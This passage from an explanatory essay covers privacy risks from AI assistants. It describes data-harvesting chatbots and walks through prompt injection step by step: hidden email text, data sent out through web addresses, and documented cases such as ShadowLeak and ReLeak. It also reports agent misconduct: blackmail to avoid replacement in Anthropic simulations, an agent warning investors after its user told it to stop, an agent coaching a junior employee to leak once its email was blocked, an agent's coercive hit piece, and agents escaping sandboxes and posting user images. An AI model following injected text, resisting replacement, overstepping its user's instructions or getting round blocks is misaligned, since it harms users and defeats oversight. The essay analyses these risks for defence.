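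The study's headline result, that manipulative strategies increased success by 205.4%, is less secure. The figure compares an average success rate of 61.7% with a baseline of 20.2%, but the paper also gives the baseline as 32.7%, apparently for the same measure. The six separate success rates average 57.1%, which would be an increase of about 75% over the higher baseline.

Participants trusted the adaptive version no less than the baseline, and in the tests without a target they trusted it more. But the baseline chatbot was also secretly collecting data. The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it doesn't repeat the comparison that made the earlier trial's reciprocal result so striking. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were true, although participants confirmed afterwards that they had used real information.

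Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models are good enough for this attack, but in their experiment small models only chose the approach, and GPT-4o wrote every reply. Mistral's lapses in the earlier trial suggest that a small model working alone would do worse.

### Chatbot stores and companion apps

An operator also needs users, and can find them through chatbot stores, where anyone can publish a chatbot with little more than a system prompt. OpenAI's GPT Store had more than 3 million customised versions of ChatGPT by the time of the trial, according to Zhan and colleagues. Some connect to outside services, which can let their creators receive what users type. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found such connections in 109 of 500 sampled chatbots.

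*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examined 1,568 chatbots with outside services and found that 738 of them (47%) collected information from conversations. The researchers tested suspicious cases by hand and confirmed that eight chatbots collected personal data they did not need. Most of these wanted an email address, usually to follow up on feedback. One asked for the user's birthday as part of a "digital immortalization" service. This data collection is careless or greedy, but very different from a chatbot feigning sympathy to learn someone's medical history.

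Companion apps, which simulate friendship or romance, resemble the reciprocal chatbot much more closely. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that there were 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Its review of five popular apps found many manipulative design features and raised urgent concerns about their privacy policies. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) notes that a sense of friendship may make people less inhibited about revealing personal details, even though a company owns the data.

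*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) provides the clearest measurement of manipulation in these apps, specifically of tactics to keep users' attention. It analysed 1,200 real farewells and found that the apps responded to 37% of them with tactics such as appeals to guilt. People who stay longer may well reveal more, but the study was not designed to measure that. The experiments show that chatbots instructed to extract personal data can do so, but none of these studies of stores and apps documents an operator who deliberately gave such instructions, and how often this happens is unknown.

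### Warning users during a chat

Software could warn people before they send something sensitive. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a panel that appears when a user presses "send". It highlights sensitive details and offers to remove them, replace them with false ones or make them vaguer. Ten computer science students tried it in a simulated version of ChatGPT. They focused on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy until they had the panel, when they took more steps to protect information. All ten used the panel in their second session, so some of the change may have come from practice.

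The panel checked for names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and dates of birth. It would have missed all six details that people most often gave the malicious chatbots. It would also have missed health and financial information, which the researchers deliberately left out to see whether students would protect it themselves. The test also used an ordinary chatbot that did not press anyone for answers.

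Zhang and colleagues propose a warning that appears when a chatbot repeatedly asks for information irrelevant to the task. This would suit the direct version, whose questions participants found irrelevant. It might not work against the reciprocal version, because participants considered its questions about as relevant as the benign chatbot's. A malicious operator will not install such a warning, so it would have to come from the store or from software on the user's device.

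A rule decided in advance may protect people better than judgement in the moment. In one of the Chinese conversations, a participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot stopped asking. Few people have such a rule about their hobbies or health. Zhan and colleagues argue that users cannot reasonably weigh every disclosure, and want stores to audit the chatbots they distribute. Before anyone uses a chatbot, an auditor who can read its system prompt could find an instruction to collect personal data.

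## Sound models hijacked by text they read

Prompt injection, unlike a backdoor, works on models that nobody has tampered with, so an auditor might find nothing wrong with the assistant's system prompt or weights. An outsider only has to write something that the assistant will later read, such as an email, a comment or a web page. If the model wrongly treats that text as instructions, the outsider has hijacked it for the length of the task and could turn the assistant against its user.

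### Why models confuse data with instructions

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiters who use a model to check whether CVs meet their requirements. A candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiters' software joins its own instructions and the CV into a single prompt, then relies on the answer as if the model had kept the two separate.

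SQL injection is a similar attack on databases. A carelessly written website builds database commands by inserting the text visitors type into a form, so a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries solved this problem. The programmer writes the command in advance, with a slot for the visitor's text, and the database never interprets anything in the slot as a command.

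A language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and the markers between the parts of its input are just more tokens. Developers can train a model to give the user's request priority over an instruction in an email, but this only makes the model less likely to follow that instruction. They also can't isolate the model from the email completely, because it has to read the email to summarise it.

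### An attack on Ruth's assistant

Suppose that someone wants to read Ruth's health notes. He knows her email address and guesses that she uses an assistant.

1. He sends her an email about parking at work. Below the visible message, in white type on a white background, is a passage written for the assistant. It describes an office procedure that requires her health notes and gives a web address for submitting them.

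2. Ruth doesn't open the email. The next morning she asks her assistant to summarise her new messages.

3. The email tool returns the text of each message without its colours, so the hidden passage reaches the model looking like any other paragraph.

4. The model outputs a call to the health notes tool. Ruth gave the assistant access to her notes, so the wrapper runs the call.

5. The model outputs a request to open the web address, with the contents of the notes added to the end of it. The attacker's server records every address that anyone requests, so he now has the notes.

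6. The model writes an accurate summary of Ruth's messages, including the one about parking.

If Ruth's next task doesn't involve that email, the model will behave normally. But the email is still in her inbox, and any request that retrieves it could start the attack again.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Ruth's assistant had all three, although it did not need her health notes or web access to summarise her messages.

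### Documented cases

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, demonstrates a very similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. The researchers connected the agent to a Gmail inbox and sent it an email that appeared to be about a company restructuring. When the user asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee, the agent found the employee's name and address in another message and sent them to the researchers' server.

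The agent refused the researchers' first, plain requests. Later it accepted the task but treated the web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then found out which tools the agent had and studied its displayed reasoning. In the version that worked, which succeeded every time in repeated tests, the agent encoded the name and address before sending them, so the software that made the request received only a meaningless string. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or her employer's network could not have detected it. Nobody has confirmed a real theft by this route, according to OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*.

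An attack on software developers had the most serious known consequences of the 2026 cases. Someone put an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, a programming tool, and an AI agent that sorted the reports followed it. The agent gave away only the credential for publishing new versions of Cline, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog. But the attacker used that credential to spread OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the user's computer and every file on it. For the next eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, and there were about 4,000 downloads.

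The flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot were potentially worse for personal data, because Copilot can read a company's emails, chats and files. In early 2025, Aim Labs found EchoLeak, a way to steal data from Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more, all of which begin with an email that the user need not open. Copilot retrieves the email when the user makes an ordinary request, and then sends data out through a piece of code, the address of an image or a link to a saved file. The code could contact the attacker because a documented block on outgoing traffic failed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The researchers know of no real attacks.

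Two other flaws exposed more intimate data. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes how one email made a mail assistant copy dozens of others into an attacker's Google Form when the user asked for a summary. *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that researchers at Adversa AI hijacked Grok with a web page that the user asked it to summarise. The page held both the encrypted instructions and the key. Safety filters scan such a page without decrypting it, so they miss the instructions, which Grok then decrypts and follows, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

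Hostile text can also come from a tool that the user chose to connect. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent. His queries began to return errors containing instructions for the agent to provide his login name, his email address, its task and the instructions it was working under. He sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud said it had been trying to identify automated abuse and that a high rate of requests had triggered the text. However, the developer got the same text from a single request that carried the tool's identifier.

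Alibaba Cloud put its text in the tool's responses. A supplier could also put hostile text in the tool's description. The wrapper gives the model every tool's description at the start, so that text would be in the model's input for every task, even tasks unrelated to the tool.

| System | Personal data at risk | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | Anything in the connected inbox; in the test, an employee's name and address | OpenAI received the report on 18 June 2025, fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September |
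| Superhuman | Dozens of emails, some of them medical, legal or financial | Superhuman gave it high priority and issued a fix |
| Grok | Name, rough location, subscription tier and current chat | xAI received the report on 3 June 2026; the attack still worked on 19 August |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Work emails, chats and files | Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |
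| Alibaba Cloud's tool | Login name, email address and internet address | In December 2026 the company said it would stop returning such text as prompts |

Criminals have also begun to target AI assistants with phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's assistant.

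### Success rates and repeated attempts

Adversa's attack on Grok worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to The AI Downside. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 64%. This figure and Radware's 100% each measure one attack that researchers had already refined against one product, so they don't show how often an untested injection would succeed against a typical 2026 model.

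A test that uses a fixed set of known attacks has the opposite weakness. Deep Research would have scored perfectly against Radware's first attempts, but the final version of the attack succeeded every time. A low attack success rate in such a test may mean that the model is hard to hijack, or only that the testers stopped too early.

Even a truly low success rate gives limited protection, because attempts are cheap. If a model follows hostile instructions in 0.5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, after 200 attempts and over 99% after 1,000. The automated phishing emails in the university experiment cost about $0.03 each, so 200 attempts at that price would cost $6. If the developer made the model ten times as resistant, the attacker could get back to 63% with 2,000 emails, for $60.

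The attempts may not be independent. Perhaps one text in 200 works nearly every time and the others never do. Sending a single text 200 times would then usually achieve nothing. But an attacker who tries 200 different texts on his own account has about the same 63% chance of finding one that works, and he can then use it on other people with almost no failures. What Radware did is closer to trying different texts than to resending one.

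Failed attempts carry some risk for the attacker. David C recommends logging tool calls and investigating those that fail, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. Suppose 0.5% of attempts succeed, and the defender notices 2% of failed attempts and can permanently block the attacker after noticing one. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the defender notices then falls to about 20%, however many emails he sends. Logging helps much less if he has perfected the attack elsewhere.

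### Whether a cure is possible

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker doesn't have. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a model's confusion comes from how it processes text. Blocking known phrases fails because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Labelling outside text as data, or training the model to ignore commands in it, makes attacks harder but not impossible. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

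Other researchers have looked for ways to make a hijacked model harmless. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. One way to do it is to settle what the assistant will do before it reads any outside text. For Ruth's request to move her scan, such a design could work as follows:

1. A planning model receives Ruth's request and the descriptions of her tools, but none of her emails. It writes a plan: find the clinic's latest message, extract the times on offer, compare them with her calendar, accept one that is free and ask Hanna for a lift.

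2. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It gives the clinic's message to a second model, which has no tools and may return only dates and times.

3. The software rejects anything that is not a date or time, and inserts the rest into the plan. It takes Hanna's address from Ruth's contacts, so nothing in an email can change where the message goes.

A hidden instruction to retrieve Ruth's health notes would reach only the second model, which can't open them. The plan works like a parameterised query, with slots that can hold data but not commands. This protection doesn't depend on the second model resisting the attack, so the attacker gains nothing by sending the instruction 200 times. He could still make the second model return a false appointment time. A hostile tool description would also remain dangerous, because the planning model has to read it.

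The main drawback of a fixed plan is that it makes the assistant less flexible. When Ruth first asked about her scan, the assistant opened her health notes because the clinic's email mentioned metformin. That was useful, but in the attack, too, text in an email caused the model to open her health notes. A fixed plan would prevent the model from opening them in either case, unless Ruth had thought to mention her medicines or the software stopped to ask her.

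David C also discusses a simpler rule, which came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's permissions. A stranger has no right to open Ruth's health notes, so a model reading a stranger's email couldn't open them either. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from opening her calendar while it read the clinic's message, since the clinic has no right to see her calendar. The software would have to extract the appointment times first and pass them to a separate step.

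The disagreement over a cure is narrower than it looks, because David C doubts that a model can become immune to hostile text and the designs are built on the assumption that it can't. He also recommends using ordinary software to limit what a model can do. For a task whose steps are known in advance, the designs could come close to eliminating theft. An assistant that decides what to do next from what it has just read is much harder to protect, and Rescorla writes that nobody yet knows how to secure such agents completely.

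None of these designs guarantees an honest answer. Suppose Ruth asks for a summary of her employer's emailed settlement offer, and the email contains hidden instructions to leave out the deadline and describe the terms as generous. The assistant reads the email and shows Ruth a summary, as planned, and no data leaves the system. ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026) describes this kind of attack. The software can't restrict a summary to dates and times, and it has no simple way to check whether it is fair. Summarising each message separately would at least stop one hostile email from distorting what Ruth learns about the others.

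A hijacked assistant can also use what it knows about its user to make a false answer more convincing. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes demonstrations in which hostile text led ChatGPT and Copilot to mention the user's home address, and even when the user usually visited a café and got home. If the model that reads outside text had no access to memory or other accounts, it could not use these details. Ruth's summary would still lack the deadline, though, and she would have to read the offer herself to notice.

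## Models that misuse personal data for ends of their own

Ruth's assistant could act against her even if nobody had altered its weights or sent it a hostile email. If training had left it with a tendency to keep itself in use, for example, it might threaten to tell her employer about her depression if she cancelled the service. When an agent chooses a harmful action for its own ends and against its operator's wishes, researchers call it agentic misalignment.

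Software that looks for hostile instructions would find none, because everyone who wrote to Ruth was honest. Blocking messages to outsiders would prevent a leak but not the threat, which the assistant would make to Ruth herself in an ordinary reply.

### The blackmail simulations of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model played Alex, an agent that could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's standing instructions were to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a model that shared that outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

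Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but 12 of the 16 did so in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 96%. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 15% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him with the standard prompt, but did so in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt. In one message, Claude Opus 4 threatened to send details of the affair to Kyle's wife and superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown.

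Anthropic also varied whether the models faced replacement and whether their assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. Some models misbehaved when they faced replacement without a goal conflict, so excessive loyalty to an instruction can't fully explain the results. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat nor a conflict.

The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail would look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. Getting him fired would not have helped, because his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical means when these were available.

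The 96% rate is therefore a limited guide to how often agents will blackmail people in real use. The chance that a deployed agent blackmails someone is the chance that it meets such a situation, multiplied by the chance that it then chooses blackmail. The simulations estimate only the second number, and the lack of alternatives raises it. If one deployed agent in 100,000 were ever in Alex's position, a 96% rate would produce about ten cases among a million agents. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real case.

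### What retraining changed

The models in those simulations are now old, and Anthropic has since changed how it trains their successors. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour largely to a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When one of these models acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, probably from science fiction, about how an AI behaves in such a story.

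Researchers tested several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Approximate amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
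| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Good behaviour alone taught the model surprisingly little, even in scenarios very like the test. Explanations helped much more. The advice data is the most encouraging result, because those conversations had no tools and no AI under threat, yet the improvement carried over to an agent that had both. (The post's introduction gives the final rate as zero, but its later figures imply about 1%.)

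A good score on the blackmail test can also be misleading. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training on the test risky because it hides the problem without removing much of it. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat Ruth's health notes.

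### Leaks by models that objected to what they read

By mid-2026, researchers were finding models that disclosed information for reasons many people would admire. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for failures in newer models from six developers, in which two of the invented scenarios involved confidential information.

In one, an agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his startup. He has it tell 11 investors that there is $180,000 to share out. The company's accounts hold about $217,000, and its records list a $35,000 payment to Marcus. The company's lawyer had told him not to send any figure until she approved it.

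GPT-5.5 helped Marcus hide the payment in some runs and refused in others. In one run it sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud, and passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer. Marcus told it to stop acting, but while he was away it wrote to the investors and told them not to rely on the notice. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also warned the investors in some runs, but avoided writing in Marcus's name or sending documents. Lynch and colleagues counted how often models tampered with the company's records, but not how often they leaked information from the laptop.

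The other scenario put Claude Opus 4.5 in the role of Atlas, an assistant to a fictional team at Anthropic. Atlas found old test results suggesting that the company was about to overstate a new model's safety. It raised this with its managers, who said they had reviewed the concern, and it accepted their decision. Then the new model went on sale, the employee in charge of the tests resigned, and the old results disappeared from a shared drive.

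Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then approached Jenny, a junior researcher afraid of losing her job. Atlas told her it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career, but it also gave her a link to the evidence, mentioned that the link might soon stop working, and promised her every document if she decided to act. When she asked for help, it drafted a harmless-looking question for her to post where researchers at other companies would see it, and she posted it. Another model played Jenny and the rest of the staff, using a script that barred it from ever suggesting a leak.

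Atlas's documents were a company's secrets, but the same method would work for someone's medical records. Blocking an agent's messages is not enough if it can persuade a person to pass the information on. For example, an assistant that couldn't write to Ruth's employer could still try to convince Hanna that somebody there ought to know.

Lynch and colleagues ran the Atlas scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. They counted a disclosure only if the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six models did so once each, and the other six, including Opus 4.5, never did, for a total of 9 disclosures in 260 runs. Opus 4.5's coaching of Jenny would not have counted, because the researchers had no reliable way to score coaching automatically. They had also revised the scenario since earlier versions in which Opus 4.5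 leaked more often.

These counts are too small to rank the models. Three disclosures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from 5% to 36%, and none in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for failures and adjusted the details of each scenario to the models they were using. A model with a low count might have disclosed more often in a different version of the scenario.

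#### Whether a protective leak is misuse

Marcus's agent counts as malicious towards him even if its warning was justified. The case for the warning is stronger than it first looks, because the investors were about to rely in their tax filings on a false figure that the agent itself had sent them. Refusing any further work would not have corrected the figure. A human assistant who discovered the error might feel obliged to tell the investors.

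Lynch and colleagues nevertheless think that the agent should have refused to continue and done nothing more. A warning cannot be withdrawn, and it could put an innocent user in serious legal trouble if the agent has misread the files. They note that OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid them to act as enforcers of law or morality, and that Anthropic's rules for Claude favour raising concerns or declining to continue.

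The risk to innocent users grows with the number of people an agent serves. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 users were hiding a fraud, and the agent spotted all of them but wrongly suspected 1% of the others, it would expose 100 guilty people and 999 honest ones. A human accountant who finds one suspicious client can ask questions for a week before deciding, but the agent in this experiment had only a few files and could not reach the user.

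A general rule against such leaks seems right, though it means some victims will get no warning. The lawyer's case is harder than the investors'. She was responsible for the figure and had asked to check it, so telling her exposed much less than writing to everyone Marcus owed money.

### The attack on a software maintainer

Outside the laboratory, an agent has already used information about a real person to put pressure on him. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires every submission of new code to involve a human who understands the changes. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code, and Shambaugh rejected it. He describes the rejection as routine in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

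The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software that an attacker spread through the programming tool Cline. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded to the developer's rejection with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his past contributions for material, used them to portray him as a hypocrite and accused him of selfishness. The post was about 1,100 words long. Lynch and colleagues describe it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

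The agent had no access to Shambaugh's private accounts and used only public personal data about him. He had already removed much of his personal information from commercial databases, and he recognised at once that the author was a machine. The outcome might have been much worse if the target had been less prepared or the agent had had access to the target's inbox.

It was unclear at first whether a person had told the agent to attack Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, he found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that it was running by itself, but acknowledged that someone could have told it earlier to hit back at anyone who got in its way.

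The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, according to another post on The Shamblog. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The switching also makes it hard to blame the attack on any one provider's training. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

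The Decoder reports that the operator said the attack was unplanned, and that Shambaugh believes this. The agent had a file describing its personality, which it could edit. The file encouraged it to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech, and described it as a "scientific programming god". Shambaugh finds it easy to see how that personality would lead to the post. If the operator's account is true, nobody ordered the attack, but the operator gave the agent a combative character and then failed to supervise it. The account is not strong evidence, because it is anonymous and comes from the person with most to lose. The full history of the file would be better evidence.

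### The leaked images of ChatGPT users

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls this the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data. OpenAI identified 53 instances. The links were unlisted, so people could not find them by browsing the sites. At the time of the disclosure, most of the images were gone, and OpenAI was still trying to have the rest taken down.

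The agents were working inside OpenAI's training and testing systems, not as anyone's assistant. They had access to the images because the company trains its models partly on what customers upload. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says that the users had agreed to this, but ordinary ChatGPT users count as agreeing unless they switch off the setting that allows it. OpenAI does not train on business data unless an administrator opts in.

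OpenAI removes account details before training and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. It says it can't link the leaked images back to accounts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). This protects users from some kinds of exposure, but it leaves the company with no obvious way to tell the people affected. A photograph can still show a face, or a letter on a table. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the filtered data might still identify someone (The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*).

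OpenAI has not disclosed whether real people appear in the images, Constantin reports. It has not said when the images were uploaded, only that this happened before it introduced safeguards in response to a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It is also unclear whether the 53 cases involved 53 images or 53 users with several images each.

The reason for the uploads is also uncertain. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a test. Mills reports that the company first treated this as a security breach but later concluded that it was part of a wider pattern of models using "misaligned strategies" to accomplish difficult tasks. The image leaks came to light during the same review. An agent might, for example, have uploaded an image because another tool accepted only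 web addresses. This is a guess, but the links were unlisted, which fits a shortcut better than an attempt to expose anyone.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the break-in as a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its makers did not intend. It adds that OpenAI has not released the information that would show whether the model "knew" it was doing wrong. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that models often take the easiest route despite their rules, which can include misusing sensitive data and then lying about it.

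Leaks of this kind may prove a more common problem than blackmail, because they require only a difficult job, some personal data within reach and an agent that treats that data as material for finishing the job. Alex's blackmail depended on a threat to its existence, a guilty secret and the lack of anyone else to turn to. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post counts more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI's agents that came to light in the two months after the company first disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They range in severity from spam-like messages to that break-in, and include the agents' entry into an Australian government health data portal in June. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since found similar behaviour by their own agents.

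### The dispute over staged tests

Sceptics argue that the blackmail simulations show a model playing a role. The scenario has a deadline, an affair and an executive about to switch the AI off, so they expect a system trained to continue text to continue it as a thriller. Anthropic accepts much of this argument in its own explanation of the cause, in which Kutasov and colleagues write that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of its usual character.

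*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers more direct evidence that models learn such roles from what people write about AI. In its experiments, text about AI systems in the pre-training data made models behave worse when the prompt described them as AI assistants, and adding more text about well-behaved AI made them behave better. Both effects persisted through later training.

The objection explains where the behaviour comes from, but the behaviour can still do harm, because an agent that acts out a story through a working email account sends a real email. MJ Rathbun had been given a character to play, in a file that its operator left it free to rewrite, and it attacked a real man. Deployers also give ordinary assistants names and personalities, so models play parts outside tests too.

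One of Anthropic's 2025 experiments also counts against the simplest version of the objection, that Claude blackmailed people only because it took the scenario for fiction. The researchers told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. If the objection were right, Claude should have behaved worse when it wrote that it was in a test, but it behaved worse when it wrote that the situation was real. This isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

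The real incidents support the weaker claim that agents can misuse people's data without an outsider directing them, but they do not confirm the blackmail rates found in simulations. Rathbun used public information and had a provocative character. OpenAI's agents posted images, but no one has reported that they threatened anybody. Neither case involved an assistant using its user's secrets against her to avoid being replaced.

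Low rates in staged tests are also doubtful, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Lynch and colleagues based their main case studies on runs in which the model did not say it suspected a test, but they note that it could recognise one without saying so. They cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

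The 7% may differ from Sonnet 4.5's true rate, since interfering with a model's internal workings can have other effects. But the rise suggests that the perfect score was partly due to the model recognising the test, which is plausible because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. Newer models may also recognise the blackmail test because they read about it during pre-training. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the test. A comparison of two recent models on the same scenario may partly measure which of them recognises it.

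## Limits and legal duties on a model's access to personal data

A deployer cannot rely on test results alone if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. According to Rescorla, current best practice for agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. Ordinary software around the model should enforce these limits, so that they hold whatever the model outputs.

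The law seldom prescribes a particular limit. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", and what is appropriate depends on the risk, the cost and the state of the art. A deployer will find it harder to justify omitting a limit once that limit is cheap and well known.

### Who is responsible for the data

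Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, which Article 4 defines as the person or organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A model can't be either, because both must be people or organisations. It is in effect part of the means of processing, and the controller is responsible for what it does.

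The roles depend on how people run the model:

- Ruth uses an assistant from a company that hosts the model and decides how to use her data. The company is the controller.
- A clinic sends patients' records to a hosted model under a business contract. The clinic is the controller and the model provider is its processor. If the provider starts using the records for purposes of its own, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use.
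- A clinic runs a downloaded model on its own machines. The clinic is the controller. The publisher of the weights receives no data, so it is neither controller nor processor.
- Ruth runs a downloaded model at home for her own affairs. The GDPR does not apply to her, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts purely personal or household activity.

Suppose the clinic's downloaded model has a backdoor like Zhang and Pei's and sends a patient's details to an attacker's server. The attacker decides what to do with the stolen data and so becomes its controller, but the patient will probably never find the attacker. If the publisher planted the backdoor, the publisher is the attacker. But if an outsider poisoned the publisher's training data, the publisher has not processed this patient's record, and Article 82 allows claims only against controllers and processors.

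Article 82 makes the clinic liable for damage caused by processing that infringes the GDPR, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event behind the damage. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak does not by itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove it was adequate.

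The clinic could argue that no available scanner would reliably have found the backdoor, which may well be true. But that would only excuse the failure to detect the backdoor, and a court could still ask why software that handled patients' records could contact an unknown server.

The GDPR's household exemption leaves a larger gap in protection at home. If a model Ruth downloaded leaks her sister Hanna's messages, Hanna has a GDPR claim against whoever stole them, but not against Ruth or an honest publisher of the model.

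### Least privilege and data minimisation

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires. In an assistant, the wrapper can enforce this rule by holding the passwords itself and issuing narrow permissions for each task. If the task is to reschedule Ruth's scan, the wrapper could let the model read messages from the clinic and see which hours in her calendar are free, then cancel both permissions when the task ends. The model could still output a call to open her bank statements, but the wrapper would not run it.

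Many systems give an agent more access than the person using it has. *Identifying Privacy Risks* warns of "excessive agency", in which an agent inherits broad permissions from the systems behind it and bypasses the access controls that apply to individual users. An employee who isn't allowed to open the salary files could then learn their contents by asking the company's assistant. An agent that runs with only the permissions of the person asking avoids this.

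The matching legal duty is data minimisation. Under Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Article 25(2) extends this to default settings, which must limit how much data a system collects, how it uses the data, how long it keeps the data and who can access it. A default like Muse's permission to read push notifications would be hard to defend under that rule. The maximum fine for breaking the minimisation principle is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is twice the maximum for breaking the security duty in Article 32.

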